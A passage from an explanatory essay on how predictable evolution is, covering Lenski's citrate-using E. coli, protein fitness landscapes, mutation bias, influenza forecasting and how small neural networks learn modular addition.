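One population split into two types before generation 6,000. One type grows faster on glucose, and the other survives better after the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of the first type's dead cells. Each type has an advantage when it is rare, so both persist.

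### A cloudy flask

The liquid in the flasks contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. Citrate is there because it helps bacteria absorb iron. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but can't bring it in as food when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long treated this inability as a defining trait of the species.

On 25 January 2003, one flask looked much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case of such cloudiness, so the lab discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. In April the flask turned cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate and carried mutations found in earlier samples of the same population, so they weren't contaminants.

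Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested 1,280 bacteria from the frozen samples to date the change. They found no citrate users up to generation 31,000, about 0.5% at generation 31,500, and 15% and 19% in the next two samples. The share fell to 1.1% at generation 33,000, just before the citrate users took over. The early citrate users grew very poorly on citrate, and Blount and colleagues suggest that a competitor with a new mutation for using glucose nearly drove them out.

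### Replays from the freezer

Citrate use may have evolved so late, and in only one population, because it needed an extremely rare mutation that was equally unlikely at every point in the experiment. Or earlier mutations in that population may have made the final step more likely. In the second case, bacteria from later samples should evolve citrate use more often than bacteria from earlier ones.

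Blount and colleagues tested this prediction with three sets of replays. In the first, they restarted 72 populations under the original conditions, six from each of twelve points in the population's history, and ran them for about 3,700 generations. In the second, they spread about 390 million cells on each of 340 plates with citrate as the main food and waited 59 days. In the third, they used 2,800 plates with 10 to 20 billion cells each and waited 45 days.

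| Replays that produced citrate users | Ancestor to generation 15,000 | Generations 20,000 to 29,000 | Generations 30,000 to 32,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: restarted populations | 0 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 4 of 36 |
| Second: 340 plates | 0 of 40 | 0 of 120 | 5 of 180 |
| Third: 2,800 plates | 0 of 800 | 4 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 |

All 17 successes came from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers compared the average generation of the successful samples with what random shuffling would give, and found p-values of 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08 for the three experiments. The combined p-value was below 0.0001. The third experiment was the largest but gives the weakest support. If its eight successes had been equally likely on any plate, there would have been about a 7% chance that none occurred on the 800 earliest plates.

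Even in the later bacteria, the mutation is extremely rare. Blount and colleagues estimated a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation in clones that had already produced a citrate user, but from only two new mutants. They found none among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which puts the ancestor's rate below about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. By comparison, a typical change to one letter of *E. coli*'s DNA has a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

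A flask produces about 500 million new cells a day, so a particular DNA letter changes in some cell about every four days. At the higher rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, a citrate user appears only about once every 3,000 days, or 20,000 generations. If all 36 of the latest restarted populations had this rate, we would expect about six to produce a citrate user within 3,700 generations, and four did.

The evolution of citrate use therefore shows both of Beatty's kinds of contingency. It depended on mutations the population already had (causal dependence), and even with those mutations, it did not evolve in most replays within the time allowed (unpredictability).

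### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

Blount divides the evolution of citrate use into three steps. The first, *potentiation*, was the build-up of mutations that made the trait accessible. An unrelated test mutation was equally common in the ancestor and the potentiated clones, so potentiation hadn't raised the mutation rate in general. Genome sequencing showed that three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared. All three contained bacteria that could evolve citrate use, some more readily than others, so Blount infers that several mutations contributed to potentiation.

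*Actualisation* was the step that produced the trait. The *E. coli* gene *citT* codes for a protein that imports citrate in exchange for succinate. The gene is normally off when oxygen is present. A DNA duplication placed one copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

*Refinement* then turned a nearly useless ability into a valuable one. Blount found that the bacteria had gained extra copies of the new arrangement. Later work identified a mutation affecting *dctA*, a gene whose protein can bring the lost succinate back into the cell.

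*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) argues that the lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided. Early in the experiment, mutations with large benefits were still common, and a weak citrate user would have had little chance against lineages that carried them.

The citrate users didn't immediately replace the other bacteria, which were better at competing for glucose and persisted as a small minority. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that this minority lasted more than 10,000 generations and then died out. When they restarted the population from samples taken before the extinction, the minority survived in every replay. They concluded that the extinction was probably caused by a rare disturbance in the lab rather than by the citrate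 users evolving to outcompete the minority.

### The 2016 challenge

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that citrate use can evolve quickly. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within about a dozen generations. The mutants they sequenced had the same kinds of genetic change as Lenski's population, including new switches for *citT*. They concluded that the trait had taken so long in Lenski's flasks because of the experimental conditions.

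Blount and Lenski didn't dispute the mutants, but they rejected this conclusion. All twelve populations lived under the same conditions, so the conditions can't explain why only one evolved the trait, or why its later samples evolved it more often in the replays.

I think each side is right about a different question. When citrate is the only food, a cell that can barely use it has no competition. In Lenski's flasks, the same cell must also compete for glucose every day, and its lineage could easily die out before its citrate use improved. "*E. coli* will evolve citrate use" is therefore a good forecast under direct selection, but not for a population living on glucose.

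This doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because the ancestor produced no mutants on Blount and colleagues' plates, which also selected for growth on citrate. The strains and growing conditions differed in several ways that could matter. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, say that their remarks about contingency concerned Lenski's early interpretation of his experiment. They also note that no further citrate users have arisen in the long-term populations after another 20 years.

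### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The citrate replays concern one unusual trait, but Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, developed a method that works for any measurable trait. They took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved on maltose for 1,000 generations.

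*Adaptation* is the change in the overall average. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same founder, which started out identical. *History* is the variation between the founders' groups, after subtracting the part that chance alone would produce. If each founder has n populations,

V(history) = V(group averages) − V(chance)/n,

where V stands for variance.

Suppose two founders start with fitnesses of 0.60 and 1.00. The first founder's three populations end at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and the second's at 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24. Adaptation has raised average fitness by 0.41. Chance accounts for the standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The standard deviation due to history has fallen from 0.28 to about 0.008, so the choice of founder now has little effect on fitness. In a real experiment, we would also have to subtract measurement error.

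Travisano and colleagues found a similar pattern for fitness. The 36 populations ended with similar fitness on maltose, even though their founders had differed widely. Cell size depended more on history and chance. It was only weakly related to fitness, so selection did little to make it converge across populations.

Knowing the environment was therefore enough to roughly predict fitness, but predicting cell size also required knowing the founder. These founders had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations, so the result might not hold for founders that are less closely related.

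### From heat to cold

Orgogozo describes a larger experiment in which researchers kept 115 *E. coli* populations at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. Every population became fitter at that temperature. The researchers found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect one of two pathways. One involves *rpoB*, the gene for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and the other involves *rho*, the gene for a protein that stops the copying. Fewer populations had mutations in both genes than chance would predict.

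*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this early fork affected later evolution by moving ten of the heat-adapted clones to 19°C, five with an *rpoB* mutation and five with a *rho* mutation. Each clone founded six populations, and the original ancestor founded twelve controls. All 72 populations were to evolve for 1,000 generations, but seven died out. Six of the seven came from the two *rpoB* clones that were least fit at 19°C at the start.

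At 19°C, the surviving *rho* populations ended 6.4% fitter than the original ancestor, the *rpoB* populations 1.0% and the controls 3.4%. Part of the gap between *rho* and *rpoB* existed from the start because the *rpoB* founders were slightly less fit on average, but the difference remained statistically significant after Batarseh and colleagues adjusted for this (p = 0.029). The *rpoB* populations gained 9% in fitness over their own founders and the *rho* populations gained 7%, but that difference was not significant.

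Such outcomes would be easier to forecast under *global epistasis*, the hypothesis that a mutation's benefit depends only on how fit its carrier already is. Less fit founders should then gain more, whatever their genes. They tended to do so among the *rpoB* populations, but among the *rho* populations they tended to gain less. With only five founders in each group, this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, but it suggests that fitness alone may not be enough to forecast the outcome.

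The founders' histories also affected which genes changed in the cold. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* reports a different result from an earlier two-stage experiment, in which 16 *E. coli* populations evolved in four chemical environments and then in a shared one. The first environment affected final fitness but not the new mutations. In a yeast experiment that Batarseh and colleagues review, history also affected fitness but not the genes involved. Perhaps *rpoB* and *rho* are unusual because changes to either can alter the activity of many other genes, and so change which later mutations help.

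In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues compared how distant ancestry and recent adaptation affect the fitness of evolving populations. Both affected fitness, but only the effects of recent adaptation followed a predictable pattern. A forecaster may therefore know that a population's history matters without being able to predict how it will affect fitness.

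## Evolving proteins: how many paths and how many peaks

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene sets their order. Researchers can build every combination of a few mutations in one protein and measure each one, which is impossible for a whole bacterial genome. The measurements map a small fitness landscape and show directly how earlier mutations change the effects of later ones.

### Five mutations and 120 orders

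In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations turn a version that barely protects against the antibiotic cefotaxime into one that protects very well. Each mutation is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 variants, and the five can arise in 5! = 120 orders. They built all 32 variants, put them into *E. coli* and measured the lowest dose of cefotaxime that stopped the bacteria from growing. The dose was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations and 4,100 with all five.

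If mutations are rare and selection is strong, a mutation *fixes*, or spreads to the whole population, only if it is beneficial as soon as it arises. A path is *accessible* if every step along it is beneficial. Only 18 of the 120 orders are accessible.

The others fail because of *sign epistasis*, in which a mutation helps alongside some mutations but not alongside others. For example, G238S, which changes the amino acid at position 238, raises the dose from 0.088 to 1.4, and M182T then raises it to 32. But if M182T comes first, the dose falls from 0.088 to 0.063. That drop is too small to be statistically reliable, but M182T would have to raise the dose in order to spread, and it doesn't.

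The order of the mutations matters because each one affects both the enzyme's activity and its stability. G238S makes the enzyme break down cefotaxime faster, but it also makes the protein less stable and more likely to clump. M182T slows the reaction slightly and stabilises the protein, so it helps only once another mutation has made the protein less stable.

Three of the five mutations bring no benefit when they come first, which alone rules out 72 of the 120 orders. The accessible paths are also far from equally likely. Suppose every beneficial mutation has the same chance of being next. Half of all runs then begin with G238S, and a third of those continue with a mutation called E104K. After that, only one mutation helps at each step, so the path

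0.088 → 1.4 → 360 → 2,100 → 2,900 → 4,100

has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Under this assumption, half of all runs follow just four paths. If mutations with larger effects are more likely to fix, half of all runs follow just two.

Every path ends at the variant with all five mutations. Every other variant can gain resistance from at least one more mutation, so the landscape has a single peak. Epistasis makes the path more predictable here but does not change the end state.

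These results cover only five mutations and one antibiotic, and they assume that every step must raise resistance. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) tested looser rules. If mutations can also be reversed, there are about 18 billion possible routes, of which 27 raise resistance at every step. Allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged, or two mutations at once, makes many more routes usable, but Roy still found evolution to be highly repeatable.

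### How often each mutation arises

Even a complete fitness landscape isn't a forecast, because it doesn't tell us how often each mutation arises. Suppose two beneficial variants could be the next to fix in a population of N bacteria. New copies of variant 1 arise at a rate of Nu₁ per generation, where u₁ is its mutation rate. By Haldane's approximation, each copy has a chance of about 2s₁ of spreading through the population, where s₁ is its benefit. Successful copies of variant 1 therefore appear at a rate of 2Nu₁s₁, and successful copies of variant 2 at a rate of 2Nu₂s₂. If both rates are low, the chance that variant 1 fixes before variant 2 is its share of the total,

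u₁s₁ / (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂).

If variant 1 arises ten times as often as variant 2 but has half the benefit, its chance is 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. An estimate based only on the benefits would be one in three.

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, showed that when evolution depends on new variants arising, differences in mutation rates can strongly influence its course, even if all the rates are tiny compared with the variants' fitness benefits. Many biologists used to think that mutation rates could direct evolution only if they were high and selection did not oppose them, which is reasonable if selection mostly sorts variants that the population already has.

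The clearest evidence reviewed in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) comes from an experiment by Horton and colleagues on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could no longer swim. One strain adapted through the same single-letter DNA change in the gene *ntrB* more than 95% of the time, while the other used mutations in various genes. The strains differ near that letter in ways that don't alter the protein, and the researchers suspected that these differences made the letter mutate unusually often in the first strain. That strain stopped relying on the *ntrB* change when they removed this mutation hotspot, and the other strain began relying on the same change when they added the hotspot to it.

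The bacterium that causes tuberculosis provides evidence from outside the laboratory. The DNA triplet ATG codes for the amino acid methionine, and a single-letter change to ATA, ATT or ATC replaces methionine with isoleucine. All three changes produce the same protein, so selection should favor them about equally. But the change to ATA is a *transition*, a type of mutation that is especially common in this species. If mutation rates made no difference, a third of these changes in drug-resistant bacteria should be to ATA. In one large collection, 88 of 137 (64%) were.

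Sometimes differences in mutation rate affect which mutation evolves much more than differences in benefit do. MacLean and colleagues evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin in 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The measured mutation rates of 11 resistance mutations varied 30-fold, while their estimated chances of fixing varied only about twofold. The two mutations that evolved most often had intermediate fitness. The benefits in this experiment ranged from 30% to 90%, which is too large for Haldane's approximation (at 90%, it would give a probability of 1.8). For benefits this large, we have to replace s₁ and s₂ in the formula with the actual chances of fixing.

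### What changes in large populations

The formula assumes that each successful variant finishes spreading before the next one appears. In a large population, several beneficial variants may spread at once. If the organisms reproduce asexually, these variants can't combine in one descendant, so they compete, and a fitter variant can overtake one that arose earlier. Biologists call this *clonal interference*.

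We can estimate when this becomes a problem from Nu, the number of new mutations per generation. In simulations that Cano and colleagues describe, mutation rates have their full proportional influence when Nu is about 0.0001. Most of this influence disappears as Nu rises from 0.01 to 1.

Schenk, Zwart and colleagues (2022), in *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, calculated how population size changes the trade-off between a mutation's rate and its benefit. If one mutation arises 100 times less often than another, it needs 100 times the benefit to have the same chance of fixing in a small enough population, but only twice the benefit in a population of 200 million.

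To test the effect of population size, researchers exposed *E. coli* to rising doses of cefotaxime for about 500 generations. The bacteria carried the same enzyme that Weinreich and colleagues had studied. Seventy-two populations had about 2 million bacteria each, and another 24 were 100 times larger. The smaller populations adapted more through long deletions and duplications of DNA, which arise often but bring modest benefits. The larger ones adapted more through single-letter changes, which are rarer but more beneficial.

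The larger populations also ended up much more resistant. The dose needed to stop them had doubled 12.8 times on average, compared with 7.2 times in the smaller ones. Many of the smaller populations had deleted the gene for the beta-lactamase, which barely worked against cefotaxime at the start. The deletion helped them in the short run but left them unable to evolve a better version of the enzyme.

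A forecaster therefore needs to know the population size to decide how much weight to give mutation rates. These rates can still matter in large populations. Gomez, Bertram and Masel (2020), in *Mutation bias can shape adaptation in large asexual populations experiencing clonal interference*, modelled two traits that adapt at the same time, one with a higher mutation rate and the other with larger benefits per mutation. The trait that would adapt faster on its own dominates while the other largely stalls, and a high enough mutation rate can make the trait with smaller benefits the faster one.

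### A landscape with 514 peaks

The five beta-lactamase mutations lead to a single peak. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a much larger landscape with hundreds of peaks. They studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to live and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine letters of its gene, which code for three neighbouring amino acids. With four possible values for each letter, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, and they measured the fitness of 261,382 of them in the presence of trimethoprim.

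In about 93% of the variants, the enzyme didn't work. Papkou and colleagues analysed the largest network of variants connected by single mutations, which consists of 135,178 working variants and their neighbours. It has 514 peaks. Of these, 408 are less fit than the ordinary enzyme, and 74 have high fitness, with resistance at least 100 times the ordinary level.

Of a million simulated runs that started from randomly chosen variants, 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks, whereas standard theoretical models predict that populations on such a rugged landscape will mostly get stuck on low peaks. These runs assumed that each mutation fixes or disappears before the next one arises. More realistic simulations, in which variants could compete, gave a similar figure of 73.1%.

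High peaks are easy to reach because they have large basins of attraction. In this landscape, a peak's basin is the set of variants from which at least one accessible path leads to it. Chance determines which path a population takes, so one variant can belong to many basins. This differs from dx/dt = x − x³, where each starting point leads to only one end state. The median basin size is about 93,600 variants (69% of the network) for high peaks and 28 variants for low peaks.

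One position in the protein explains much of this. At all 74 high peaks, the amino acid at position 27 is either aspartate or glutamate. The two are chemically similar, and their DNA triplets differ only in the last letter, so a single mutation can turn one into the other. Gaining either one improves the protein so much that 78% of the runs that reached these peaks began with that change. Many rising paths then lead to different high peaks. The basins of any two high peaks share about 90% of their variants, so the 74 peaks effectively share one large basin.

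The theoretical ecologist James O'Dwyer points out in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) that high peaks could instead have had steep, narrow sides that few populations ever found.

The same overlap makes it hard to predict which high peak a population will reach. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 variants. Runs from the same variant ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, with only 36% of the runs ending on the most common one. We can therefore predict high resistance with some confidence, but even if we know the starting variant and the whole landscape, our best guess at the final DNA sequence will usually be wrong.

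Which peak a population reaches can matter when the environment changes. Some high-fitness variants also resist a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, but others don't. A doctor who switched to the modified drug could therefore get different results against populations that had seemed equally resistant.

When several peaks are within reach, mutation bias can affect which one a protein evolves to. Cano and colleagues explain that without epistasis there is only one peak, so mutation bias can change the path to it and the length of that path, but not which peak is reached.

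I wouldn't treat 76.5% as the chance that a real infection would evolve high resistance. Only 13% of the variants in the network have a working enzyme, so most of the simulated runs started with a broken one, whereas a real population would normally start with one that works. The experiment also covers only nine letters of one gene, and the huge shared basin may be due in large part to the importance of position 27.

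In landscapes for other parts of the *E. coli* genome, some high peaks are easy to find and others are not. Researchers have mapped several of these landscapes for the short DNA sequences where proteins attach to turn genes on or off. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports that high peaks generally had larger basins than low ones, and that the basins of two high peaks shared between 36% and 48% of their variants on average, depending on the protein. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, the basins of high peaks ranged from a single variant to 52.5% of all variants.

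### Ancient proteins and the loss of predictability

These landscapes describe a few positions while the rest of the protein stays fixed, but over millions of years the rest changes too. Joseph Thornton's group at the University of Chicago studies the effects of those changes by inferring the sequences of ancient proteins from their present-day descendants and making the ancient proteins in the laboratory.

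One of these proteins is an ancestor of the receptors for steroid hormones such as oestrogen and cortisol. These receptors control genes by attaching to particular DNA sequences, and long ago one lineage switched to a new target sequence. Thornton's group varied four positions in the part of the protein that recognises DNA, which gives 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of amino acids. Hundreds of them performed the new function at least as well as the combination that actually evolved. Knowing the new function in advance would therefore not have been enough to predict the protein's amino acid sequence.

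All of these alternatives depended on earlier *permissive* mutations, which don't improve the new function but allow later mutations to produce it. The mutations that prepared one *E. coli* population to use citrate had a similar role. Different alternatives could depend on different permissive mutations. If evolution had started from another sequence with the same original function, it would probably have reached a different solution.

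In *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022) measured how long knowledge of a mutation's effect remains useful. They measured the effect of every possible single amino acid change in the DNA-binding parts of a series of ancestral and living steroid receptors spanning 700 million years. Over this period, the effects of most mutations became uncorrelated with their original effects. A mutation could be harmful in one ancestor, acceptable in a later one and harmful again after that.

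The effects of mutations mostly changed gradually and in no preferred direction, at a fairly steady rate for each mutation. Park and colleagues attribute this to many weak interactions across the protein, each of which slightly shifts a mutation's effect when another position changes. Given this pattern, we can calculate how quickly a forecast will lose accuracy.

Suppose a mutation currently reduces a protein's performance by 1 unit, and its effect changes like a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.5 units over 100 million years. The chance that the mutation has become beneficial by then is about 2%. After 400 million years, the chance is about 16%, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and has doubled to 1 unit. We can estimate how uncertain the mutation's future effect is, even though we can't predict which way it will change. In his doctoral thesis,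 Park (2022) proposes using the measured rates in this way to estimate when evolution becomes unpredictable.

Laboratory evolution shows the same dependence on history. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reports experiments that selected for new binding abilities in reconstructed and living proteins with a shared history of about a billion years. The new abilities evolved readily from ancestral and living proteins that had the same binding abilities at the start, but the mutations behind them depended strongly on the starting protein. The influence of chance was about the same for older and younger proteins. The paper therefore advises protein engineers who want a variety of solutions to start from several distantly related proteins.

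### Forecasting influenza

Forecasts are easier over a year than over millions of years, especially if the competing variants already exist. Seasonal influenza is a practical test, because health authorities must choose vaccine strains months before the season begins. Haemagglutinin, the viral surface protein that human antibodies recognise, keeps changing.

Łuksza and Lässig (2014), in *A predictive fitness model for influenza*, forecast the frequencies of *clades*, groups of viruses descended from a common ancestor. If a strain has frequency xᵢ this year and estimated fitness fᵢ, its predicted frequency next year is proportional to

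xᵢ exp(fᵢ).

A clade that makes up 20% of the viruses and whose fitness is 0.5 higher than that of all the others would therefore grow to about 29%. The model raises a strain's estimated fitness if it has changed at sites where antibodies attach, since people's existing immunity then protects them less. It lowers the estimate if the strain has mutations elsewhere in haemagglutinin, which are more likely to damage the protein.

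Łuksza and Lässig tested the model on past influenza seasons, using only earlier data for each forecast. The model correctly predicted growth for roughly nine in ten of the clades that grew, and decline for roughly three in four of those that declined. These forecasts are useful for choosing a vaccine, but they only cover competition between existing strains and can't account for new mutations that appear later.

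It is harder to predict whether a particular amino acid change will take over. *Limited predictability of amino acid substitutions in seasonal influenza viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, 2021) found that the best predictor was how common the change already was. Knowing whether it was at a known antibody site added little. We would expect the same if selection had no effect on the change, because a change found in 30% of viruses would then have a 30% chance of taking over.

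## Neural networks that learn modular addition

Influenza forecasters work from samples of a huge virus population, but researchers can read every parameter of a small neural network before, during and after training. If the task is simple enough, they can also work out how the trained network solves it. The most studied task of this kind is addition modulo p, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. On a clock face p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers a and b, scores every possible answer c, and chooses the one with the highest score.

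### Numbers on circles

Before training, the network has no information about the order of the numbers. Each number has its own list of adjustable parameters, its *embedding*, and these start out random. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that the embeddings often ended up on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where

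w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, as on a clock. With k = 17, each step from one number to the next covers 17/59 of the circle, so the numbers appear in a different order. Frequencies k and p − k give the same arrangement in opposite directions, so there are 29 different frequencies for p = 59.

The networks usually contained several circles. One network, which had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, answered every question correctly. When Zhong and colleagues removed everything from its embeddings except one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

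### Clock and Pizza

Two algorithms can find the answer from these circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered the first, now called *Clock*, in a trained transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Clock adds the two angles using the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is then

cos(w(a + b − c)),

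which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The identity requires the network to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. A transformer can do this with *attention*, a step that calculates from the inputs how much weight to give each of them.

*Pizza*, which Zhong and colleagues discovered, needs no such multiplication. It first averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

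The midpoint lies at half the required angle or, if the first factor is negative, directly opposite. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the right result in both cases, because 180° doubled is a full turn. The score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a clock face of radius 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To compute 10 + 3, Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Pizza finds the midpoint between the two points, which is at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. But this midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the correct answer scores 0.26 instead of 1. For 0 + 1, which has the same answer, the midpoint is also at 15° but the score is 0.97. Pizza fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always at the centre, so it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the sums differ.

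Having several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. If p is 59 and the two numbers differ by 29, Pizza's extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 but nearly 1 at frequency 2.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a layer of ordinary hidden units, or *neurons*, doubles an angle. The neurons use the ReLU activation, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and it votes for answers at twice that angle. If the neurons' directions are spread evenly round the circle, their total vote approximates an integral,

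∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over all directions φ. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

### Attention and width

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on a − b, as Pizza's formula predicts. Their measure, *distance irrelevance*, is near 0 if the score depends only on a − b and near 1 if a − b hardly matters. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

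They then trained transformers with an adjustable attention strength, from 0, where every input gets the same fixed weight, to 1, where attention works normally. Networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention strength. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention, which favours Pizza because it relies on linear layers.

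So in 2023 it seemed possible to predict the algorithm from two design choices, at least away from the transition. But some networks appeared to combine Clock and Pizza, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work to analyze.

### A race between frequencies

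He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, made a much more specific prediction about which frequency each neuron will learn. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on all 529 possible sums for p = 23, where there are 11 different frequencies. After training, each neuron's weights followed cosine waves of a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The input weight for the number j was α cos(wj + φ) and the output weight for the answer j was β cos(wj + ψ), where the output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ.

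A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 waves, each with its own magnitudes α and β and its own phases. Its *misalignment* is the angle D = 2φ − ψ, measured from zero the short way round. For each frequency, while the weights are small, He and colleagues' analysis gives approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D,

dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.)

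No frequency appears in another's equations, so each evolves independently. Under the third equation, every misalignment moves towards zero. Under the first two, a wave grows faster as it becomes better aligned, and a larger wave also aligns faster. If two waves start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smaller misalignment therefore becomes larger and stays larger. He and colleagues prove that, from such a start, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

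Suppose three frequencies start with equal magnitudes and misalignments of 20°, 60° and 120°. Solving the equations gives the following growth in β, as a multiple of its starting value.

| Starting misalignment | When the leader has grown 10-fold | When the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10 | 100 |
| 60° | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 120° | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The wave that starts at 120° shrinks at first, because cos D is negative. It is back to its original size when its misalignment has fallen to 60°, and from then on it repeats the path of the second wave, but too late to catch up. Once the waves are aligned, doubling their magnitudes makes them grow four times as fast, so even a short delay leaves a wave far behind.

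With ordinary random weights, the magnitudes also differ, and a larger starting magnitude helps a frequency win. We can still forecast the winner by solving the three equations separately for each of the 11 frequencies, which is much easier than training the network. The outcome is another case of implicit bias, since many different assignments of frequencies to neurons would fit the data equally well.

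### What the proof assumes

The equations require starting weights so small that the network still assigns every answer about the same probability. Under that condition, one neuron's weights hardly affect another's training. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps, training data that includes the complete table of sums, and neurons that square their input instead of using ReLU.

The 512-neuron network used ReLU and AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, so the single-frequency pattern doesn't depend on the squared activation. He and colleagues also started ReLU neurons with a single frequency k and found that small amounts of other frequencies appeared, such as 3k and 5k in the input weights. According to their analysis, the push towards the r-th multiple of k is roughly 1/r² as strong as the push towards k. Squared activation is worse in practice, because a few well-aligned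 neurons grow so quickly that the rest contribute little.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a network on only 75% of the sums and added *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights. The network first memorised the training examples, and each neuron had a leading frequency mixed with remnants of the others. Weight decay later removed the remnants, and the network began to correctly answer sums it hadn't been trained on. The race between frequencies therefore seems to occur with incomplete data too, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

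### The case for one abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

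A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this. But a neuron with a given frequency responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. (An exact *coset* here is a set of numbers that share a remainder, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10 on a clock face, which all leave 1 when divided by 3.) Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and only the correct answer scores highly in all of them.

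This explains why a few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. A modulus 100 times larger needs only nine.

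McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learned all the available frequencies, as in He and colleagues' experiment. They also found that adding another layer or letting the network learn its embeddings reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, but they don't know why. A forecaster can therefore use the architecture to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but the abstract algorithm doesn't determine which ones.

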